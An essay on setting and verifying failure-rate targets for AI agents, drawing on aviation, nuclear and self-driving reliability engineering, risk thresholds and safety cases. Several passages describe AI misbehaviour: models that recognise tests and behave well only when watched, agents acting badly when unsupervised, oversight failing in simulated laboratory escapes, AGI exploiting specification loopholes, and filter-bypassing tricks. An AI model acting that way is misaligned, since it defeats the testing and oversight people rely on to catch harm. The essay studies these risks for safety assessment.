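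Vance compared these with Redwood's injury filter, which was right about 99.997 percent of the time, and concluded that people were about five orders of magnitude more reliable. Vance's explanation was that machine learning benchmarks measure average performance, while driving and surgery depend on the worst case. Vance had also worked on an AI system for McDonald's drive-throughs. The developers did not let its language model generate any text, and people wrote and approved every spoken line in advance.

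The size of the gap depends on what counts as a decision. If a driver makes one decision per mile, the fatal error rate rises to one in 100 million decisions, and if a driver makes 10,000 per mile, it falls to one in a trillion, although the number of deaths is the same. Vance called the numbers rough but was confident that people would be many orders of magnitude more reliable by any reasonable method.

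Self-driving cars no longer support that conclusion. Vance cited them as a technology stuck in testing, but Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several cities. Assuming 100 decisions per mile, its cars have a crash involving serious injury or death about once every 9 billion decisions. Human drivers on the same roads would have one about every 470 million. Waymo's rate reflects the whole service, not just its neural networks.

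Several readers also pointed out that a driver who drifts out of the lane normally steers back, so few of the 100 decisions per mile are matters of life and death. One reader recalled that pilots make an error about every six minutes but have time to notice and correct it. Others credited the engineers who design roads and cars. Surgery became much less deadly because surgeons improved their tools, training and procedures. All of this belongs in the risk budget under safeguards and the share of failures that do irreversible harm.

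Another reader replied that this doesn't help a machine that can't use the same safeguards. A nurse who knows how surgeons usually go wrong may not recognise the mistakes of a robot. If people are reliable only within a system that developed around human errors, replacing them with a machine could still make the system less safe.

Vance also left out deliberate harm, comparing murder to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Pilots have deliberately crashed about eight of roughly a billion commercial flights in fifty years. A risk budget for AI has to include deliberate harm, because the catastrophe is the same whether the agent caused it by mistake or on purpose.

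### Letting the machine abstain

A machine may also reach a low error rate by declining to answer the hard cases. One of Vance's readers guessed that existing networks could misread fewer than one handwritten digit in a million if they could answer "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2 percent. Another doubted that networks could reliably identify the cases they were likely to get wrong. The suggested method was to adjust the network's confidence scores to match its actual accuracy and have it abstain when its confidence was below 90 percent.

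That 90 percent confidence threshold is much too low for an error rate of one in a million, because a well-calibrated network is wrong one time in ten when it is 90 percent confident. MNIST, the standard test set for handwritten digits, is also too small to demonstrate such a low rate. It has 10,000 images, and a perfect score on the 99.8 percent that the network answered would show only that its error rate is below about three in 10,000.

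A deployment can still tolerate a much higher underlying failure rate if the agent abstains when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the agent hands 1 percent of its dangerous actions to a person, and these include 99 percent of those it would have got wrong. If the person makes no mistakes, the agent's underlying failure rate could be 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁵. The person would have to review about three actions a day. This method fails if the agent is confidently wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that on one of their two benchmarks, agents had not generally become better at telling their successes from their failures.

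The system also needs a safe fallback for when it abstains. If IDx-DR returns no result, the patient is no worse off than before the test, but a car that stops in a freeway lane because its confidence is low creates a new danger.

### Risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers how developers of the most advanced models could use limits on harm when deciding whether to train or release one. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold instead requires extra safety measures once a model can do a specified thing, such as give useful instructions for making a biological weapon.

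Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk thresholds mainly to decide where the capability thresholds should be. Suppose the limit is one additional attack on a power grid in 1,000 years, and ten groups attempt an attack each year. A model with a certain level of hacking skill would raise each group's chance of success by one percentage point, and the developer's filters stop 99 percent of attempts to use it. The added risk is

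10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ per year

which just meets the limit. The developer could then make that level of skill the capability threshold, and require filters at least this good for any model that reaches it. If the filters actually stopped only 90 percent of attempts, the risk would be ten times the limit.

The main advantage of a risk threshold is that it limits harm directly. Capability thresholds for hacking and biology, by contrast, may permit very different amounts of risk without anybody noticing. Setting a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after spending heavily on a model, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. Finally, a risk threshold leaves developers free to find the cheapest way to comply.

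The main disadvantage of risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. In the power grid example, all three inputs are guesses, and a company that wanted to release its model could choose favourable ones. Koessler and colleagues suggested that regulators could check the estimates or require outside assessors. Even so, they thought that until the estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

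Choosing a limit is also hard. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mostly copy limits from other industries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits they reviewed ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Someone would also have to decide which harms count toward a limit for AI. If each company counted only the risk its model adds to the risk from competitors' models, each could justify a reckless release by pointing to the others.

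### Russell's comparison with nuclear power

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, has proposed an acceptable risk of human extinction from AI. In December 2025 testimony for a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, he said people would accept a risk "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He wanted confidence that AI was no more dangerous than background risks such as asteroids.

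Stuart Russell said that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million per year, and that the AI industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million" (Mint, *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit*, 2026). He didn't explain the factor, but it fits his other statements. In Gardels, *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, he says the heads of AI companies estimate the chance of extinction at between 10 and 50 percent. Dividing those estimates by one in 100 million gives 10 million to 50 million.

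This calculation divides a total probability by a yearly limit. If the 10 percent were spread over 20 years, it would be about 0.5 percent a year, and the factor would be about 500,000.

Russell's figure of one in 10 million for a nuclear meltdown is also uncertain. Tanit Koch, a columnist, reports that he used one in a million. The American target for core damage is one in 10,000 per reactor-year, a thousand times less strict than one in 10 million, and the world's reactors have had accidents at about the target rate.

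By another comparison, Russell's limit looks lenient. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he starts with a limit of one in 10 million for a nuclear meltdown and makes the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter, at between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Extinction would kill about 8 million times as many people as an accident with 1,000 deaths, and would also prevent all future generations. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be far below one in a billion.

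None of these corrections would make a 10 percent risk acceptable. Even 0.5 percent a year is about 50 times the American target for core damage, which usually kills far fewer people. People therefore disagree mostly about whether the risk is anywhere near 10 percent. Russell testified that the risk is very difficult to estimate, partly because nobody understands how these systems work, and that he didn't know where others' estimates came from.

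Benthall (2026) objects in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that the danger has no precise definition. He treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is. An engineer can identify the hazard when a reactor loses its cooling, but "AI" could refer to many systems and many ways of causing harm. Sarah Erfani, who spoke on the same panel as Russell in New Delhi, told Mint that she didn't expect catastrophe within five years but wanted work on the risks to start now.

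Russell would make developers responsible for resolving the uncertainty, just as an aircraft manufacturer must show that an airliner is safe before selling it. In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he acknowledged that "safe" is too vague to prove and proposed a few red lines instead. Developers would have to show that their systems won't copy themselves without permission, break into other computers or advise terrorists on biological weapons. In September 2026 he described such conditions as a barrier across the track, which a company can pass only after demonstrating safety, and contrasted them with merely slowing down (NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*). NDTV reported earlier that year that he had also asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

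According to Russell, companies reply that they can't make high-confidence statements about their systems, and that requiring them would let China take the lead. Russell attributes this inability to the technology they chose. He compares them to an imaginary aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers and then complains that the FAA wants proof that the birds won't eat anyone.

Some people who share Russell's fears think he asks for the wrong kind of evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject waiting for a mathematical proof in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the danger of superintelligent AI. They argue that a proof applies to the real world only if its assumptions about the world are right. Littlewood and Strigini gave the same warning about proofs of software. The objection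 is strong against Russell's preference for mathematical guarantees, but weaker against his red lines, which could be tested statistically. Current models might not pass such tests, judging by the unsanctioned actions AISI recorded.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, calls this probability the Compton constant. The name comes from a story the paper describes as apocryphal, in which the physicist Arthur Compton and his colleagues went ahead with the first nuclear test after estimating the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere at less than 3 × 10⁻⁵.

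The constant, p, applies to a single attempt to keep a new system under control. If companies make such an attempt every τ years, and one failure would be permanent, the probability of still being in control after t years is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If two new systems are released each year and each carries a 1 percent risk of loss of control, the chance of having kept control falls to half after about 34 years. To keep to one expected loss of control in a thousand years, the risk from each system could be at most one in 2,000. Releasing systems less often would also reduce the yearly risk, so agreeing on the risk per system would not settle how much risk society faces.

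According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark says he calculated a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He argues that it isn't enough for companies to say they feel good about the risk. PC Gamer reports that he believes that if several companies agreed on a calculation, the result would create political pressure for safety measures.

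Publishing the calculation would at least show the assumptions behind it, unlike a bare estimate of 10 or 90 percent. But there is no theory of AI comparable to the physics that was available for the atmosphere. Engels and colleagues measured how well weaker language models oversee stronger ones in four games, including the party game Mafia and a role-played escape from a laboratory. In three of the games, they estimated that oversight would fail 87 to 91 percent of the time against a much stronger model. That is close to Tegmark's figure, but they warn that the games are simplified and that pretending to escape is very different from escaping. They don't estimate the constant itself, and they note that experts disagree widely, with Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, putting the risk near zero. The name "constant" is misleading because the probability depends on the system and its safeguards.

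### What developers and regulators use now

Developers have mostly set thresholds based on capabilities. By 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a policy that tied extra safety measures to what a model can do. That year, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, but they left open whether to define them by capabilities, estimates of risk or something else. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting thresholds mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and gave much less attention to how likely that harm was.

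A capability is easier to measure than a risk, because a developer can test whether a model completes a hacking task but can't test how many criminals will try to use the model. However, the developer can't use the test result directly in a risk budget. Two models with the same skill may pose very different risks if one has strong filters and anyone can download and modify the other.

Some developers also rate risk in words. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports on the model's testing, uses terms such as "low". Readers could take a low risk of catastrophe to mean one in 100 a year or one in a million a year, and the second would take about 10,000 times as many failure-free trials to support. The FAA's aviation guidance also uses verbal terms but attaches a number to each. An AI developer could do the same and state how uncertain the number is.

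Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to decide in advance which risks they will accept. They have to define tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, and may add estimates of the risk itself. Each company sets its own criteria, as medical device manufacturers do under ISO 14971. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk limits, since the public bears the harm.

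In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases, which are arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe, before frontier training runs. The timing matters because an agent can cause harm during training, before any release decision. One proposed kind of safety case relies on AI control, meaning monitoring and restrictions designed to work even if the model tries to defeat them. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), nobody has yet demonstrated such a case.

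Writing a safety case before training adds a further difficulty, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The developer can point to earlier models, but Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning about track records implies that a few safe models would justify only limited confidence in the next one. Most of the argument would have to rest on the restrictions around the new model. Engineers can test those restrictions beforehand, but only against existing models.

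## Whether a probability per action makes sense for systems that adapt

The risk budget in the previous section allowed an AI agent a fixed failure rate, such as one failure in 100,000 dangerous actions. The agent's actual failure probability may change as users bring it new kinds of work, attackers look for its weaknesses, and its developer replaces the model every few months. Some of the resulting objections to using a probability per action apply to any failure rate, including those for aircraft and reactors, while others are more serious for AI.

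### Counting actions

Unlike flight time, which is measured in hours, an agent's actions have no natural unit. An agent can delete 100 files with 100 commands or with one short script. A limit of one failure in 100,000 commands would therefore allow 100 times as many failures with the first method, although the danger is the same.

Engineers can avoid this problem by choosing a unit that the agent's style of working doesn't affect. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest miles, hours of task time or calls to software tools, depending on the system. To show why the unit matters, they use reports of "disengagements" in California between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement occurs when a test car leaves autonomous mode, and it need not involve a crash.

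| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove by far the most miles. Public lists of AI incidents rarely include how much the systems were used, so Pan and colleagues would use these lists to study causes but not to calculate rates.

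Even with a good unit, failures may come in clusters. Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to fall by about 2 percent a month. But the monthly counts had twice the variance that independent events would produce, and once Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish the trend from zero. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses two probabilities instead of one: the chance that an execution of the program fails, and the chance that an execution fails if the previous one did. This would suit an agent that has misunderstood its instructions and makes one wrong tool call after another.

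### Where the chance comes from

Another objection is that a trained network has no failure probability, because its mistakes are systematic. Butler and Finelli accepted this about ordinary software, and wrote that software reliability is to that extent meaningless. But they replied, as Littlewood did, that errors are unpredictable because inputs are unpredictable. Language models also add some randomness when they choose words.

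Any such probability depends on the operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines this profile with evidence of how well a network handles small variations in its inputs to estimate the probability that the network misclassifies a random input. The table shows the basic idea with invented numbers for a network that reads road signs.

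| Conditions | Error rate | Share of driving now | Share after a change of route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 10⁻⁵ | 95% | 90% |
| Dusk | 10⁻³ | 4.9% | 9% |
| Low sun in the camera | 5 × 10⁻² | 0.1% | 1% |
| Overall | | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The change of route makes errors more than five times as common. The developer can calculate this without retesting the network, because only the shares have changed.

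The calculation leaves out any condition that nobody listed. According to the National Academies committee, it is hard even to define what a set of training pictures covers, because every picture is far from every other when the distance is measured pixel by pixel. Existing methods also have difficulty recognising inputs unlike the training data.

The profile is harder to predict when people respond to the system. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) points out that people adapt to a system and find uses for it that its designers did not intend. They may also stop checking its work. If reviewers catch 90 percent of an agent's mistakes at first, but only 50 percent after months of seeing mostly correct results, five times as many mistakes get through even though the agent's own error rate has not changed.

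A developer can respond by making the target conditional on a defined setting and then enforcing that setting. For example, a claim about a hospital's agent might hold only for certain tasks, and only while staff catch at least 90 percent of the errors the hospital deliberately introduces. Waymo's operating limits serve a similar purpose. However, a conditional target covers less of what people want from a general-purpose system.

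### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker chooses inputs to make a system fail. In an example from the National Academies report, an image classifier labelled a school bus as an ostrich after someone changed the photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. A random photograph would almost never contain that exact pattern of changes, but someone who can calculate it can use it every time. A network that fails on one random picture in a billion could fail on nearly every picture from an attacker.

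An analyst can still separately estimate how often attacks occur and what share of them succeed, as in the power grid example in the previous section. But the share that succeed can change suddenly. A trick for getting past a chatbot's filters may be unknown one day and on a public forum the next, and it may work almost every time until the developer blocks it.

Security engineers often avoid estimating these probabilities. Instead, they define a "design basis threat", which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as the counterpart of the worst earthquake or flood that a nuclear plant must withstand. For an AI agent, this might be a skilled attacker who has a week and no access to the model's weights. Testers then try to break the system under those conditions. The result is easier to interpret than a failure rate, but it depends on choosing the right attacker, and the list of possible attacks on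 AI may be very long.

### Copies that fail together

Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together. Most of this research has not yet been peer reviewed, but the finding is consistent with Waymo's fleet-wide faults.

A probability per action can be correct on average and still leave out the risk of many systems failing at once. Suppose that 10,000 copies of an agent each have a one in 10,000 chance of a serious failure per day. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails each day, and somebody repairs the damage. If all the failures instead come from one trigger that affects every copy and occurs once in 10,000 days, the average is still one failure a day, but all 10,000 copies fail together about once every 27 years. If they were running hospitals or power stations, there might be nobody left to repair the damage.

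Joint failures need a separate limit, which aviation sets in effect by treating a shared cause as a single failure. It is hard to confirm that a system meets such a limit, because the trigger may not appear during any reasonable test. Developers can also use different models for different jobs. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diversity makes a system more reliable, but they think it is very difficult to say by how much.

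### A probability that changes during a task

Butler and Finelli assumed a constant failure probability per input. In a footnote, they warned that a changing probability would require even more testing. Testers would have to put the system into a state typical of each moment in its mission and then give it random inputs.

An agent with a long memory of its current task is a system of this kind, because its behaviour on the five-hundredth step may depend on everything it read in the previous 499. To show a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ at one stage of a task, testers need 30,000 trials without a failure, so checking 20 stages separately would take 600,000. A developer can reduce this work by clearing the agent's memory at regular intervals. MAKER, the system that solved the million-step puzzle, started every step from a short, standard prompt, which made its error rate much easier to estimate.

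### What past success can prove

A model also changes each time its developer updates it. Under Littlewood's conservative rule, evidence from earlier versions does not count towards the new version's reliability. That seems excessive after a small change, but counting all of the earlier evidence would be reckless.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for finding a defensible position in between. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when tests produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on this prior, and a convenient but unjustified choice can be dangerous. In the conservative method, the assessor states only beliefs that evidence supports. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical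 Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the calculation then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those consistent with these beliefs.

Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most p, where p is larger than ε. The least favourable prior puts the whole of θ at exactly ε and the rest just above p. After n clean trials, the assessor can claim that the target is met with confidence

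θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The table shows how many trials without a failure the assessor needs to be 95 percent confident that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴, given different levels of initial confidence that it is at most 10⁻⁵.

| Confidence before testing | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | None |

The rule of three gives 30,000, so good earlier evidence can remove the need for most of the testing, while a sceptical assessor needs more than the usual amount. If ε equals p, the trial results cancel out of the formula and the confidence stays at θ however long the testing lasts. An assessor who can say only "I am 90 percent sure it meets the target" has not ruled out that the system either barely meets the target or barely misses it, and no number of failure-free trials can distinguish those two cases.

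*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies this method to a self-driving car that moves from autumn and winter to spring and summer in the same city. The assessor assumes the new conditions are no worse than the old ones, so the earlier miles can count towards the new claim.

The assumption that a change makes things no worse is harder to defend for a retrained model than for better weather. Earlier evidence still has some value after retraining, but that value can shrink quickly with repeated updates. Suppose an assessor has 95 percent confidence in the old version and is 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, confidence in the new version is only 85 percent. After five such updates without new tests, it could be as low as 45 percent.

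A developer can limit the harm in the meantime by releasing each version in stages. Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes earlier work on this approach, in which a small amount of safe operation justifies a little more. The approach depends on good records. In the paper's example, a monitor that can overrule a car's driving software makes 50,000 decisions, intervenes twice when it should not, and twice fails to intervene when it should. A log that records only "four failures" does not show which ones were dangerous. Salako and Muhammad found that even assessors who try to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. It can also be hard to tell what counts as a failure, because if the monitor brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to work out whether the car would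 have crashed otherwise.

Pan and colleagues propose treating every retained change as a repair, including any that an AI system makes to itself. Each version gets a number and its own independent tests, and engineers compare failure rates before and after. This works for frequent failures, such as Cruise's disengagements per mile, which fell by about 7 percent each month, but not for the rare failures in the risk budget. The risk budget example had 100,000 dangerous actions a year, or about 8,300 a month. At the allowed rate of 10⁻⁵, a version that lasted a month would have less than a 10 percent chance of failing at all, so engineers would usually have no failures to compare.

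### Systems that recognise a test

Testing is statistically valid only if the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have revealed this, because each would have triggered the same software.

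Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model might behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because test scenarios often look artificial and the model may have learned to respond to such signs. Suppose a model recognises 99 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Then only about 30 of 3,000 clean trials provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. By the rule of three, those 30 trials show only that the failure probability is below 10 percent, whereas 3,000 informative trials would show that it is below one in 1,000.

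Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but they may not know how well they have succeeded. Sampling from real use is safer. The emissions fraud was discovered after researchers measured the cars' exhaust on the road. For an agent, the developer could have a separate program hold each dangerous action until a person or another system approves it, and count how often the agent proposes something harmful. This would give a failure rate under real conditions without the harm.

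The method still has a gap if the agent can tell when its actions are being checked. An agent that behaved badly only when nobody could stop it would have a perfect record until then. Its failure rate under supervision would not apply once the supervision ended, so a developer who takes this possibility seriously has to keep supervising it.

### The precedent of human operators

People also adapt, learn and behave better when watched. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power have reached different conclusions about whether to assign failure probabilities to people.

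The FAA assigns no probability to errors by pilots or maintenance staff. Manufacturers instead consult pilots and specialists in human performance to judge whether the crew can do what is needed in time, and may have to confirm that judgment in a simulator. Such a judgment proved badly wrong in the 737 MAX accidents.

Nuclear analysts assign error probabilities to operators' actions because an event tree needs a probability for every step, including those that people carry out. In THERP, their best-known method, which dates from the early 1980s, analysts break a job into small steps, such as reading a dial or turning a switch, and look up an error probability for each in a table. SPAR-H, a simpler method, starts with an error probability of one in 1,000 for carrying out an action and one in 100 for diagnosing a problem. The analyst then adjusts these for conditions such as stress, time pressure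 and training. For example, the probability for an action doubles under high stress and doubles again if the task is moderately complex, which gives one in 250.

THERP also corrects for dependence between people, since a second operator may simply trust the first. If two operators each make a certain mistake once in 100 times, and their errors are independent, both will make it once in 10,000 times. When the analyst judges the dependence to be high, THERP raises the second operator's error probability to about 50 percent once the first has erred, so both fail about once in 200 times. A similar correction might work for an agent and a monitor built on the same model, although nobody has the records needed to determine its size.

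These methods have been moderately accurate. In a British exercise in the 1990s, 30 assessors used THERP or one of two other methods to estimate error probabilities that were known from records. About 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the recorded value. Later studies compared predictions with the performance of real crews in simulators and found considerable differences between methods and between analysts using the same method.

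An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten can identify a system's weakest part, as in Ashmore's example, but can't show that the system meets a very strict target. Human reliability analysis can still use old tables of error rates because operators in 2026 make much the same kinds of mistake as operators did in 1980. A similar table for language models would be out of date within months.

### Average cases, worst cases and specifications

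A failure rate has meaning only if someone can define what counts as a failure, which is partly why machine learning and safety engineering fit together so poorly. As the National Academies report describes it, a learning algorithm adjusts a model to reduce a "loss", which measures its errors on the training data. The loss is usually an average, so one disaster in a million training examples has very little influence on the result unless the developer gives it extra weight. Safety engineers instead try to list every harm the system could cause and reduce each risk until it is tolerable. The committee considers the gap between a 5 percent error rate and aviation's targets essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone, and concludes that designers will have to build safe systems around components whose perception is often uncertain.

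Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the problem is deeper for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do any intellectual work people can. He wrote *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* partly in reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called for hundreds of pages of specifications with acceptable error tolerances. Byrnes's former colleagues could build guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for the sun's outer atmosphere because they understood exactly what each part had to do and in what conditions. An AGI that founded and ran an innovative company would have no such specification, because its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of.

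One possible answer is that a specification need only list what the system must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that if a capable AGI followed such a list to the letter, it would find loopholes. If it reliably followed the spirit of the list, the list could be as short as "Don't do bad things." Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AGI would follow either the letter or the spirit.

Another answer is to test each system before building a slightly more capable one. Byrnes objects that no safe test resembles a world in which millions of AGIs invent technologies and could take power. He compares gradual testing to checking whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere by first testing one a tenth of the size.

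One of Byrnes's readers suggested a more modest aim, such as making a single response from a language model safe 99.99 percent of the time against certain attacks. Byrnes considers this better than nothing but compares it to a car that is very reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and has never driven in cold rain. His objection is strong against using today's failure rates to predict how a future AGI will behave, but much weaker against rates for an agent that does one kind of work within enforced limits. Byrnes still thinks that AGI will need something like high-reliability engineering, and that nobody yet knows how to provide it.

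### Alternatives to a rate

Aviation regulators can handle hazards whose probability nobody can calculate. The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment from its usual probability limits because too many different events can lead to an evacuation, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. It also exempts certain single brake failures, whose frequency it considers impossible to determine. Under a separate rule, no such failure may more than double the aircraft's braking distance. The manufacturer can meet that rule without knowing how often the brakes fail.

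Developers could limit the consequences of an agent's mistakes in the same way. If an agent can spend at most $100 a day and can't delete backups, developers know the most damage it can do by overspending or deleting backups, whatever its failure rate. This approach is less useful for harms that are hard to cap, such as those caused by bad advice to a government.

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, developed a method of hazard analysis that treats safety as a problem of control and needs no failure probabilities. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, give it in the wrong situation, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. For an agent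 that manages a database, the analysts might find that deleting old records is safe except while a backup is incomplete. They would then add a control that blocks deletion at those times.

One of Byrnes's readers recommended this method for AI because analysts need to specify only the unwanted outcomes and the states that make them possible. It can also reveal accidents in which every part works as designed, which the parts' failure rates don't account for. Analysts still have to think of the dangerous states, however. The method doesn't measure how much risk remains, so a regulator could not use it alone to decide whether an agent is safe enough.

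Bloomfield and Rushby favour assurance cases, their general term for safety cases. They want the case to state both how safe the system is and how confident the assessors are, so they keep the failure rate but support it with an argument. Critics add "defeaters", which are specific reasons why the argument might be wrong, and the developer must answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to show that a disaster is impossible, which is more convincing than calculating that it is improbable. For example, a civil reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material.

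They say that none of the company or national AI frameworks they examined in 2025 mentioned basic engineering strategies such as backing up a weakly tested component with a strongly tested guard. They think random tests and attempts to break a model give very low confidence by themselves. They also report that no modern aircraft accident has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. The accidents involving software that they know of came from wrong or missing requirements, as with the 737 MAX. If the same holds for AI, a precise failure rate measured against the wrong requirements would be of little use.

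Pan and colleagues would combine several of these methods over a system's life. Engineers would define failures and operating conditions, look for causes, test the system under stress, record failures in use and check whether each repair worked. The written case for the system's reliability would expire whenever the model, its data or its tools changed. An independent gate would check irreversible actions until the controls had been shown to work in practice. Someone would then have to measure the gate's own failure rate, meaning how often it let a harmful action through, but the gate is a simple device that can stay the same when the developer replaces the model.
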